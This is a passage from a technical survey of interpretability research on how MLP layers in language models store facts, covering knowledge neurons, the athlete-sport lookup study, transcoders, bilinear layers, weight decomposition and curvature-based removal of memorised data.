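In 2022, Dai and colleagues used a refined version of the third step to find what they called knowledge neurons in BERT. Their method, integrated gradients, measures how the answer's probability changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. The same eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, whereas neurons that stored separate facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer for 17 of the prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average. So the method had found neurons that strongly affected the probability of the right answer, but mostly by lowering it.

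Balogh's explanation is that many of these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", regardless of the fact. He named 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Five of them fire together and favour common words, ten suppress wrong candidates, five mark paragraph and clause boundaries, and seven are active on most ordinary text. He describes these neurons as a readable routing program and the other 3,045 as an entangled remainder.

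"Program" is too strong a word for what these neurons do. One neuron indicates which of two states the layer is in, but setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh himself calls it a vote counter. Removing all 20 neurons outside the ordinary-text group raises perplexity by only 2.1%. The neurons' names describe when they fire but explain little about how the layer arrives at a particular word.

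He also argues that the layer does harm on ordinary text. When at least five of the seven ordinary-text neurons fire, as they do on 89% of tokens, the layer slightly lowers the average probability of the correct token. But where all seven fire, the layer improves exact prediction, moving the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times.

The unnamed neurons' combined output ranked the right token in the top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that the layer doesn't retrieve facts. However, an MLP can determine which of the leading candidates the model predicts without ranking the answer highly on its own, as the layer-10 MLP did in Lv and colleagues' study of the same model. The last layer is also an unlikely place to find stored facts if early MLPs fill in a subject's attributes. Balogh's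 results are good evidence against treating influential neurons as stored facts, but they don't settle whether the key-value reading holds in earlier layers or for the BERT neurons that Dai and colleagues studied.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain completely how Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They prompted the model with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

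For athletes with two-token names, the researchers reduced the lookup of the athlete's sport to a small part of the model. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position, where the vectors of the two names add up. MLPs 2 to 6 then transform the sum so that a linear classifier can read the sport after layer 6. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The researchers could remove MLP 1 and all attention from layer 2 onwards from the lookup without much loss. The remaining five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons, gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

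The team compared two ideas about how the neurons in these MLPs respond to combinations of names.

### Does each neuron recognise names by itself?

Under the first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, many neurons work independently. Each acts as an AND gate for several athletes, detects their names directly from the summed vectors, and outputs every fact the model has stored about them. The Google DeepMind team derived three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed.

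If the neurons work independently, later MLPs shouldn't need the output of earlier ones. To test this, the researchers cut the connection between one pair of MLPs at a time by replacing the earlier one's contribution to the later one's input with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2. This drop alone doesn't prove that the neurons depend on each other, because MLP 2 might make some fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, that later layers rely on.

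The second prediction was that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, since recognising the name is the same task each time. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and removed each neuron in turn to see how much worse the model did on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between two facts whose answers were years, 1984 for his NBA draft and 1992 for the Olympics.

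For the third prediction, the team needed a measure of how far a neuron acts as an AND gate. For a neuron's value f, they computed:

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

If f is a sum of separate contributions from the two names, the terms cancel and the excess is zero, for the same reason that additive logits cannot store the four-fact table. For a perfect AND gate, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The researchers measured the excess before and after the activation function in neurons that directly affect an attention head that extracts the sport. If these neurons recognised the pair of names on their own, all of the excess should appear at the activation function. In the median neuron, only about 23% did. Most of it was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier MLPs must have started combining the names.

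### Scrambling the name first

Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first few MLPs would turn each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the others (the "hash"), so that later neurons could respond to any chosen group of athletes. Without this step, a neuron that takes the plain sum of two names as input and fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two pairs contain the same four names. Even random weights could produce the hash, and the later layers would store the facts.

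If the early layers did pure hashing, they would contain no information about sports. The researchers trained linear probes after each layer and tested them on names held out from training. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly across layers, although it rose noticeably between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing should also work the same way for famous and unknown names, but the MLPs' output vectors were larger for known ones.

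One result favoured the hypothesis. For any linear function, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The outputs of most of the MLPs were 60–70% of the way from this pattern to having no linear structure. The early layers therefore scramble names to some extent, while also adding information about the sport.

This mixed version is hard to refute. In a further experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector the part that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. A neuron that responds to baseball players still separated them from other athletes somewhat better than chance, which seemed to show that it used information unique to each person. The researchers then realised that a noisy "baseball" direction common to all the players could also survive the removal, so the result was compatible with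 both explanations.

### The baseball neuron

The neuron in this experiment, number 6045 in layer 5, was the most readable one the team found. It fires more strongly for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. It promotes "baseball" through a later attention head. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the right answer's typical probability fell from about 85% to 75%.

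Besides resembling an entry in a key-value memory, the neuron also amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already written, since its input direction partly matches its own output direction (cosine similarity 0.46). It must do more than amplify, because it still separates the players well when its input weights can't read that signal. In news articles it fired mostly in baseball contexts and for some other sports, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links". So even a neuron that passes most of the five steps has several roles, and without it the model still gives a fairly high probability to baseball as the players' sport.

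Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind stopped after six to seven months of full-time work. They had refuted the simple hypotheses but could not say how the 50,000 neurons produce the right sport. They advise treating the early MLPs as an extended embedding table, with a vector for each known name, and studying how later layers use that vector. They also checked whether early layers in general concentrate on nearby tokens, as this view suggests, and found that they do so only partly.

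They also point out that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons. With three possible sports, the facts amount to at most about 2,400 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Boris the Brave measured in small networks, 1,200 weights could hold them, and a single neuron in these layers has 5,120. Nearly everything the five MLPs do must therefore concern other things, and a dataset of this size gives a researcher little evidence for separating the recall of these facts from the rest.

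### One fact on shared neurons

A small made-up example shows why the five steps fail even when we know every number. Three neurons contribute to the lead of "basketball" over "baseball". This lead must be positive for the first two athletes and negative for the last two.

| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Lead of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
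| Tim Duncan | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| George Brett | +1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Babe Ruth | +2 | +1 | −4 | −1 |

All four answers are right, but no single neuron stores any of them. Neuron C, which resembles the real baseball neuron, is most active for the baseball players but fires for everyone.

Polysemantic neurons like these are the most obvious difficulty. Training a model to keep most neurons inactive at any time does not always give each neuron a single meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes one-layer models trained this way. One neuron fired for three unrelated patterns, including "it" before "'s" and "many" before "of", and no other neuron indicated which pattern was present. The model could still distinguish the patterns because the current token also reaches the read-out through the residual stream.

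The researchers then cut that route, so that the read-out received only the MLP's output. After this change, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words like "was" after the pronouns and "acy" after the "m". A linear read-out can separate such cases by activation strength alone, as it does in the selector recipe for hand-written networks. Someone who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it responds to "diplomacy" and miss the pronouns.

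Superposition explains why neurons share facts. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, and Nanda and colleagues guess that it knows more facts than that. A rough calculation supports their guess. Each neuron has 24,576 weights, and picking one answer from 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits. At 2 bits per weight, each neuron would have room for some 3,000 facts, so a network that gave each fact its own neuron would waste nearly all of its capacity.

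Cancelling contributions make removal tests unreliable. Removing neuron A leaves all four answers in the table right, so A looks useless. Removing B also leaves Michael Jordan's answer right. But removing both A and B reduces his lead to −1 and makes the answer wrong. Neuron C works against the right answer for both basketball players, so a test on these two alone would suggest that the network is better off without it. But removing C makes the answers for both baseball players wrong. In a real layer, thousands of neurons may contribute, and there are far too many groups to test. The loss is more informative than accuracy here because it can change even when the answer doesn't.

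Many different solutions are also equivalent. Contributions of +5, −2 and 0 would give Michael Jordan the same lead of +3. Some differences between networks are trivial, such as the order of the neurons, but others are not. For example, hand-written networks can store the same table whether they mark an answer with active or inactive neurons. A training run from different random weights may produce a different arrangement, so reading one network in full may not help with reading the next.

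### Splitting a neuron into word lists

Separating each neuron's meanings would make the layer readable if having several meanings were the only obstacle. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate them using only the model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the read-out matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. When a neuron concerns one topic, a few tokens tend to have extreme scores while the rest lie close together, a pattern called high kurtosis. Among Llama-2-7B neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

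Their method, ROTATE, looks for a direction v that stays close to w but has higher kurtosis, by maximising:

λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + cosine similarity of v and w

λ sets the balance between the two terms. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. This produces a set of word lists, which the researchers call vocabulary channels.

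In a test of these channels, a language model described each one and wrote texts that fit the description. In two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the texts for 46–71% of the descriptions activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did, compared with 34–49% for the best rival method and 17–25% for random channels. When given inputs that strongly activate a neuron, a language model also picked the right channel description out of five in 49–60% of cases.

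Removing a channel from a neuron's weights silenced the neuron on the inputs assigned to that channel and left its response to other inputs nearly unchanged. The silencing partly follows from how the test works, because the researchers assign each input to the channel with which it has the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product.

ROTATE gives a fuller description of what a neuron responds to. Its descriptions did particularly well on moderate activations, where the older practice of looking at the strongest activations is weakest. But it analyses neurons one at a time, so even a complete list of neuron C's meanings wouldn't show that its −1 for Michael Jordan is harmless because A and B outweigh it. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, the method also produces half a million channels for each type of weight vector, and someone would still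 have to work out how they combine.

### Can an explanation be shorter than the table?

The last difficulty may be impossible to remove. An explanation of a network usually relies on meaningful intermediate steps. For example, a network that recognises cats may first detect edges, then ears. The Google DeepMind team calls features that many examples share macrofeatures, and features specific to one example or a few closely related ones microfeatures. If a macrofeature helped to predict an athlete's sport, the task would allow generalisation and wouldn't be pure memorisation. So in a pure memorisation task, the intermediate steps can contain only macrofeatures that don't help, such as "first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of individual athletes.

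Every neuron can be interpreted exactly by listing its output for each person, but this only replaces one lookup table with thousands, one for each neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge represents "3 × LeBron James + 1 × Aaron Judge", plus a similar term for everyone else. The layer's output is a sum of such lists.

The team concludes that a memorising network may have no explanation shorter than the table it memorised. Counting bits partly supports this, since random answers can't be described in fewer bits than the table takes.

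A network that purely memorises can still be readable, because the counting argument concerns the entries and not how the network stores them. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, but "find the surname in alphabetical order and read across" explains how to use it. Similarly, we can say what every neuron in the selector recipe does, even when the answers are random. Garcia and colleagues make this claim for their own construction, which they say offers a constructive interpretability of fact storage in place of a mechanistic one.

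These examples can't show that training produces anything so orderly. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't favour a readable scheme, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and there are probably far more ways of fitting the data that nobody could read. The reply establishes that a short account of a trained network's storage scheme could exist, but nobody has found one.

The Google DeepMind team discusses what such an account might look like, for instance that each neuron makes a weak, independent guess and the layer adds up the guesses. But when one such hypothesis fails, a slightly different one can always be proposed, and the team knows of no efficient way to search through them. They also doubt that knowing the layer adds up weak guesses would be much use if the guesses themselves still meant nothing. Another option is to explain why a model gives an answer, instead of how,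 by tracing the answer to the training texts that influenced it most. This is trivial for a network trained only on a table of facts, but it could be informative for a language model.

Most real facts can be explained more fully than this. When two attributes are correlated, such as a point's colour and shape in one of the team's examples, a network can save space by storing them jointly, and the shared part may be readable. The limits apply in full only to the exceptions to such correlations.

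### Rules don't always make a network readable

Small MLPs that learn general rules are often hard to read too, which suggests that memorisation is not the main obstacle. Researchers at Anthropic tried to explain networks of one to three layers, each with 16 to 64 neurons, that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These networks generalise to images they have never seen. Without a hidden layer, the analysis is simple, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With a single hidden layer, the neurons already look inscrutable, and the researchers know of nobody who has explained how even these networks work.

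The researchers had some success with a method that breaks activations down into a larger set of features. Many of the features corresponded to different ways of drawing a digit. But to reproduce the activations accurately, the method needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. With one feature per image, the description is nearly a lookup table, even though the task has a rule. The researchers couldn't tell whether the features were real parts of the computation or just clusters of similar images. They write in the notes that the field has had little success with MLP layers in small networks trained on real data, and they suggest superposition as one of several causes.

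However, a network trained on a small, clean task can still be hard to interpret if the task has no rule. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels. They knew all the data, and the networks had learned nothing else that could interfere. They report that these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, though they published no details.

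Neither study tests the same network on both a task with a rule and a task without one, so we can't say how much of the difficulty each cause accounts for. But if digit classifiers with a few dozen neurons are also hard to explain, memorisation can't be the only cause.

### Where the weights can be read

Some small rule-following networks can be read neuron by neuron. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that learn logical formulas. The input is a list of true or false variables, and the network has to output "yes" if all the variables in at least one of several groups, called clauses, are true. After training, some neurons have large positive input weights for exactly the variables of one or more clauses, so anyone who knows the clauses can find them in the weights. Other neurons suppress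 false "yes" outputs.

This allows a test that is hard to do in a language model. Kodama and colleagues made networks unlearn one clause and then checked whether it was still in the weights. They used three methods:

- gradient ascent, which trains the network to do badly on the clause
- task vectors, which subtract the weight changes that extra training on the clause would produce
- distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the old one using only data without the clause

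They set up each method so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still knew the others. Then they trained the network further and counted how often it relearned the clause within 60 passes through the data, where relearning meant recognising the clause in at least 80% of cases. In the table, a distance of 0 means that the weights of the neurons that detect the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means that they are perpendicular to the old weights.

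| Method | Distance from the old weights | Recovered after training on the clause | Recovered after training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 100% | 46% |
| Task vectors | 0.004 | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 100% | 0% |

The first two methods removed the clause from the network's answers but not from its weights, and training on unrelated clauses often brought it back. The weights moved almost straight back along the path of the unlearning, so random drift is an unlikely explanation. The distance for distillation is less informative than it looks, because a newly trained network's neurons needn't line up with the old ones even if it stores the same clauses. The recovery figures are better evidence that distillation removed the knowledge.

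Testing only behaviour, as in the last two of the five steps, would have made the clause appear erased in all three cases. Reading the weights revealed the difference because a clause has parts that receive large weights in the network. An arbitrary fact such as Michael Jordan's sport has only the two names and the answer, and the weights for "Michael" and "Jordan" are also used for every other Michael and Jordan the layer has memorised.

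## Replacing the layer with a model that is easier to read

If a trained MLP is too hard to interpret, researchers can replace it with something more readable. They can imitate the layer with a larger network that uses few neurons at a time, build models with a simpler nonlinearity from the start, or rewrite the weights as a sum of simple pieces. These methods work best on patterns that many inputs share. Arbitrary facts have little in common with each other, so a replacement can match the original on average text and still fail to reproduce them.

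### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while keeping most of its own neurons, called features, inactive. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as follows for an MLP input h:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

TC(h) = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + b

Feature i has an input direction eᵢ, an output direction dᵢ and an activation zᵢ, while cᵢ and b are constants. Training minimises:

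|MLP(h) − TC(h)|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

Once we know which features are active for a prompt, the ReLU has no further effect. In a one-layer model with a transcoder in place of the MLP, and with the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the path from attention to the logits becomes linear:

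logits = U(I + Σᵢ dᵢeᵢᵀ)h + constants, with i running over the active features

An ordinary ReLU layer also becomes linear when we fix its active neurons, but it has far more active neurons to follow. The frozen map holds only for inputs that activate the same features. If one feature is the AND gate for Michael Jordan, the map frozen on his name would subtract the basketball direction when applied to Serena Williams, whereas the real feature would output zero.

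In deeper models, feature i contributes zᵢ(dᵢ·eₖ) to the input of a later feature k at the same position. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Circuit tracing starts from an output or a feature and works backwards, keeping the largest contributions at each step. Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to work out what one GPT-2 small feature responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They traced the feature's inputs to semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets, and correctly guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations.

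They also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model must continue with a later year. In one layer, keeping only a few transcoder features preserved this behaviour better than keeping only a few neurons, but even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. Years follow a rule, so we can't infer from this result how a transcoder handles unrelated facts.

Ameisen and colleagues extended circuit tracing in 2025. Ladner and Althoff note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that the replacement can be patched for an individual prompt. The patch adds back what the transcoder missed, so the output is right again. But if the transcoder missed the part that identifies an athlete's sport, that fact is now in the patch, which the trace doesn't explain.

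### How the training objective treats rare facts

Suppose a fact requires an amount a of some unit-length output direction, and only one feature can supply it. If the feature supplies z, the loss on that prompt is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The feature therefore falls short by λ/2, or supplies nothing if a is below λ/2.

If the fact comes up in a share p of all tokens, having the feature lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)². When the number of features is limited, they go to common patterns. A rare fact can displace a pattern 1,000 times as common only if its a − λ/2 is more than about 32 times as large.

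Losing the feature can change the answer without noticeably changing the average error. If the transcoder replaces the last MLP and its output is off by a vector r, the lead of token t over token s changes by (Uₜ − Uₛ)·r, ignoring normalisation. Suppose t is the right token, the MLP's output has length 10, the missing part has length 1, and Uₜ − Uₛ has length 2 and points the same way as the missing part. The squared error is 1% of the output's squared length, but t's lead falls by 2 logits, so if it led by 1.5, it now trails by 0.5. If such a fact comes up once in 100,000 tokens, the missing feature adds about 0.00001% to the average relative error.

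Dunefsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by the average loss on 3.2 million tokens, in which this fact would appear about 32 times.

### About one feature per unrelated fact

A transcoder has a single layer of ReLU features, so one feature, like one neuron, cannot pick out an arbitrary list of basketball players from the sum of two name vectors. The transcoder can use a separate feature for each athlete, or it can use overlapping features whose errors cancel, but the overlap brings back the mixed meanings that the transcoder was meant to remove.

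A transcoder with a separate feature for each fact would be readable, but it could need far more weights than the model itself. A GPT-3 neuron has room for about 3,000 facts, by the earlier estimate. If one layer used all that room for unrelated facts, its transcoder would need about 147 million features and 3.6 trillion weights, roughly 20 times as many weights as all of GPT-3. This is an upper estimate, because real layers don't use all their capacity for facts. The published transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons.

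The problem is smaller once earlier layers have marked someone as a basketball player, because one feature can then cover all the players. A transcoder may therefore be better at explaining how a model uses a stored fact than how it retrieves one.

### A formal test of faithfulness

Ladner and Althoff ask how far transcoders can be trusted when the input changes slightly. They also test sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a vector from sparsely active features instead of predicting the MLP's output. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, the two outputs differ by at most δ in each entry.

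To build such a set, they reworded sentences from Wikipedia, recorded the vectors at a chosen word, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. An attack then searched the box for the point that changes the 20 strongest features most. The table shows the overlap for transcoders, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list.

| Model | One synonym swapped | Whole sentence rephrased |
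|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.31 means nine or ten.

The attack doesn't establish Ladner and Althoff's conclusion that even minor rewordings flip the dominant features, because it can choose any point in the box, and most of those points correspond to no sentence. In their main example, the rewording replaces "someone" with "somebody", but the features about biology vanish only at a point that the attack found near the reworded sentences. GPT-2 also changed its predicted next token for 21% of the rewordings that swapped one word for a synonym, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model's behavior.

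The bounds on δ are better evidence, because the attacks also produced large errors, especially in later layers. Retraining a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2's layer 6 cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features at every point in the box.

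Such guarantees are still too loose for exact prediction. An error of δ in every entry can change a token's lead by up to δ times the sum of the absolute entries of Uₜ − Uₛ. If δ is 1 and the 768 entries average 0.1 in absolute value, the right token would need a lead of about 77 logits to be certain of staying ahead. The experiments also don't measure factual recall, and a dictionary that uses far fewer features may have dropped rare facts.

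### Layers that multiply

The second approach changes the layer before training. A bilinear MLP applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

g(x) = Wx ⊙ Vx

An output matrix then maps the products back to the residual stream. Neuron i computes (wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x), which acts as an AND without a bias or an activation function. If wᵢ is the Michael direction and vᵢ the Jordan direction, the product is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 if either name is missing. One such neuron also solves the crossed table of four facts. If a₁ and b₁ are coded as 1, and a₂ and b₂ as −1, the product is 1 for both X pairs and −1 for both Y pairs.

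Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that the whole layer is a table of products. For any output direction, such as "basketball", the weights combine into one symmetric matrix B, and the layer's output along that direction is:

xᵀBx = Σₖ λₖ (qₖ·x)²

The vectors qₖ are the eigenvectors of B, and the numbers λₖ are its eigenvalues. This formula is exact for every input and requires no sample of text. For the Michael Jordan neuron, the two eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the name directions, because the product of two numbers equals a quarter of (sum² − difference²):

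| Name | Michael part | Jordan part | Sum² | Difference² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable eigenvectors captured much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. A few eigenvectors can't summarise random facts, however. Suppose 1,000 first names and 1,000 last names all have perpendicular directions, and the layer stores a random yes or no for each pair. The part of B that connects first names to last names is then the table of answers. A random table of this size almost always has full rank, so B has 2,000 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, twice the number of rows in the table. We can still look up any single fact by multiplying B by the two name directions.

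The Hebbian memories of Garcia and colleagues are also bilinear layers, so this design can store facts efficiently. Because their input weights are random, none of their neurons has a clear meaning, even though each layer has an exact formula.

The method doesn't carry over directly to the MLPs in existing models. ReLU and GELU can't be written as a fixed table of products, and SwiGLU passes one of its two factors through a nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues describe bilinear layers as a drop-in replacement because they perform competitively, but a model has to be trained or retrained with them and may then store its facts differently. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that noisy training and weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the features easier to interpret. Both measures tend to discourage memorisation, so the benefit may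 not extend to a layer that stores many arbitrary facts.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

The third approach, used in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), keeps the trained weights but writes each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. The method looks for the smallest set of these simpler matrices needed for each input, and it tests a candidate set by randomly masking the matrices outside it. If those matrices don't matter for the input, the output should stay the same.

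The linear associative memory shows what this could achieve for facts. We built its matrix by adding one piece per fact, so we know how to split it. With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, standard linear algebra can rebuild the same matrix from only 1,000 pieces, but nearly all of them are active for every key. The split by facts needs only one piece for each key, so a method that favours few active pieces per input would tend to produce it.

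In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter and applied it to a language model. The output must stay the same even when an adversary chooses which pieces to remove. This rules out pieces that look irrelevant only because their effects cancel.

But a memory in superposition relies on such cancellation. In the example with 10,000 facts, the right answer leads a given rival by about 1. Removing a random half of the other facts typically changes this lead by about 0.1. If an adversary removed only the facts that happen to help the right answer, the lead would fall by roughly 4.5. The true split by facts therefore passes the random test but fails the adversarial one, although an MLP that suppresses overlaps between keys would do better. The example shows that the two tests can favour different descriptions of the same memory.

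The same matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B, which is much larger than the usual toy networks. Their method helps only if the feature dictionary includes the fact, so a rare athlete missing from the dictionary could be missing from the pieces too.

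### A test case without its mechanism

Researchers often develop these methods on toy models whose workings they think they know. Braun and colleagues introduced one such model in 2025, along with an earlier method for splitting weights. The model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which they called compressed computation. If so, it would be doing on a small scale what a memorising layer seems to do when it stores more facts than it has neurons.

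The evidence was the model's loss. A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per function. The trained model reached about 0.06.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The model embeds its inputs along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so each target output also contains small amounts of the other inputs:

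target for output i = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

The matrix M describes this mixing. When the researchers made M smaller, the advantage shrank, and without M it disappeared. When they moved a model trained with mixing to the clean task and continued training, its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where M had its largest eigenvalues.

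The trained model had therefore been using the mixing and gave no evidence of 100 separate functions. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how, since weights they derived from M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the same loss. Better-than-expected loss is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The result doesn't rule out networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. Hand-written memories already store more facts than they have neurons, and they make safer test cases because their mechanism is known.

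### Removing the directions that few examples use

Goodfire's separation of memorised data from general computation also splits the weights, but it sorts the pieces by loss curvature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, describe the method. For each weight matrix W, they record two things on about 20 million tokens: the activations going in and the gradients on the output side. They then find the main directions vⱼ of the activations, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ. The matrix is a sum over all pairs:

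W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of each pair is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature until they account for a set share of the total, and deletes the rest.

Memorised data ends up at the low end because curvature is averaged over many examples. The loss on a single memorised example can be very sensitive to some direction, but if that direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the others, its average is only 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

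The researchers edited the MLPs in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, keeping 60% of the curvature. The original model exactly recited 99.9% of a set of 48-token passages from its training data, and the edited model recited 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers did not use to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which trains on examples of the text to forget, left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also raised perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

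Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for companies and their chief executives but barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city.

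Part of the contrast between passages and facts comes from the scoring, as in Menta and colleagues' recitation tests, because one wrong token makes a whole passage count as wrong. The edited model's passages did differ widely from the originals, but an early error can also cause that. The performance losses therefore don't measure how much each task depends on memorised weights.

An experiment with images avoids this problem, because each answer is a single label. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these random labels, down from 81.6%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, and it gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images. Losing the memorised labels helped here because they were wrong. In a language model, the same kind of edit also removes true facts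 that few texts mention.

The method separates groups of weight directions but doesn't locate individual facts. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have erased the memories permanently, since further training may bring them back.

### Counting only the net contribution

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that a replacement may be unnecessary because the original model is already simple if we count the contributions to a prediction correctly. He splits a token's logit into contributions from individual MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads. Most of these contributions cancel each other out. In a 12-layer model he trained, 53 contributions were enough to reach 90% of the net total for a typical prediction, while reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values took 23,971.

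He also searched for small sets of components that could produce the prediction alone. With all other components at the last position set to zero, a typical set of eight, out of 46,080, still gave the same token, while eight random components never did. The finding also held in 12 models from other developers, where the typical set had between 2 and 16 components.

These sets are far from a full explanation of a fact, because the rest of the model still runs at every earlier position. For "The capital of France is", thousands of neurons could look up "Paris" at the position of "France", and the eight components at "is" might only have to copy it. The search also uses the known answer at every step, and different starting points often lead to different sets. In a fifth of the pairs where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no component in common.

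The net count can also leave out components that matter for other facts. In the made-up three-neuron network, the net count for either basketball player would leave out neuron C, even though the answers for both baseball players depend on it.

Oskin reports adding a new association by writing it into one spare neuron, which moved the desired token from rank 578 to rank 1 but raised the loss on other text by 0.25%. This resembles a transcoder with one feature per fact and has the same drawback. If the increases simply added up, 100 such facts would raise the loss by 25%.

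### What a replacement should get right

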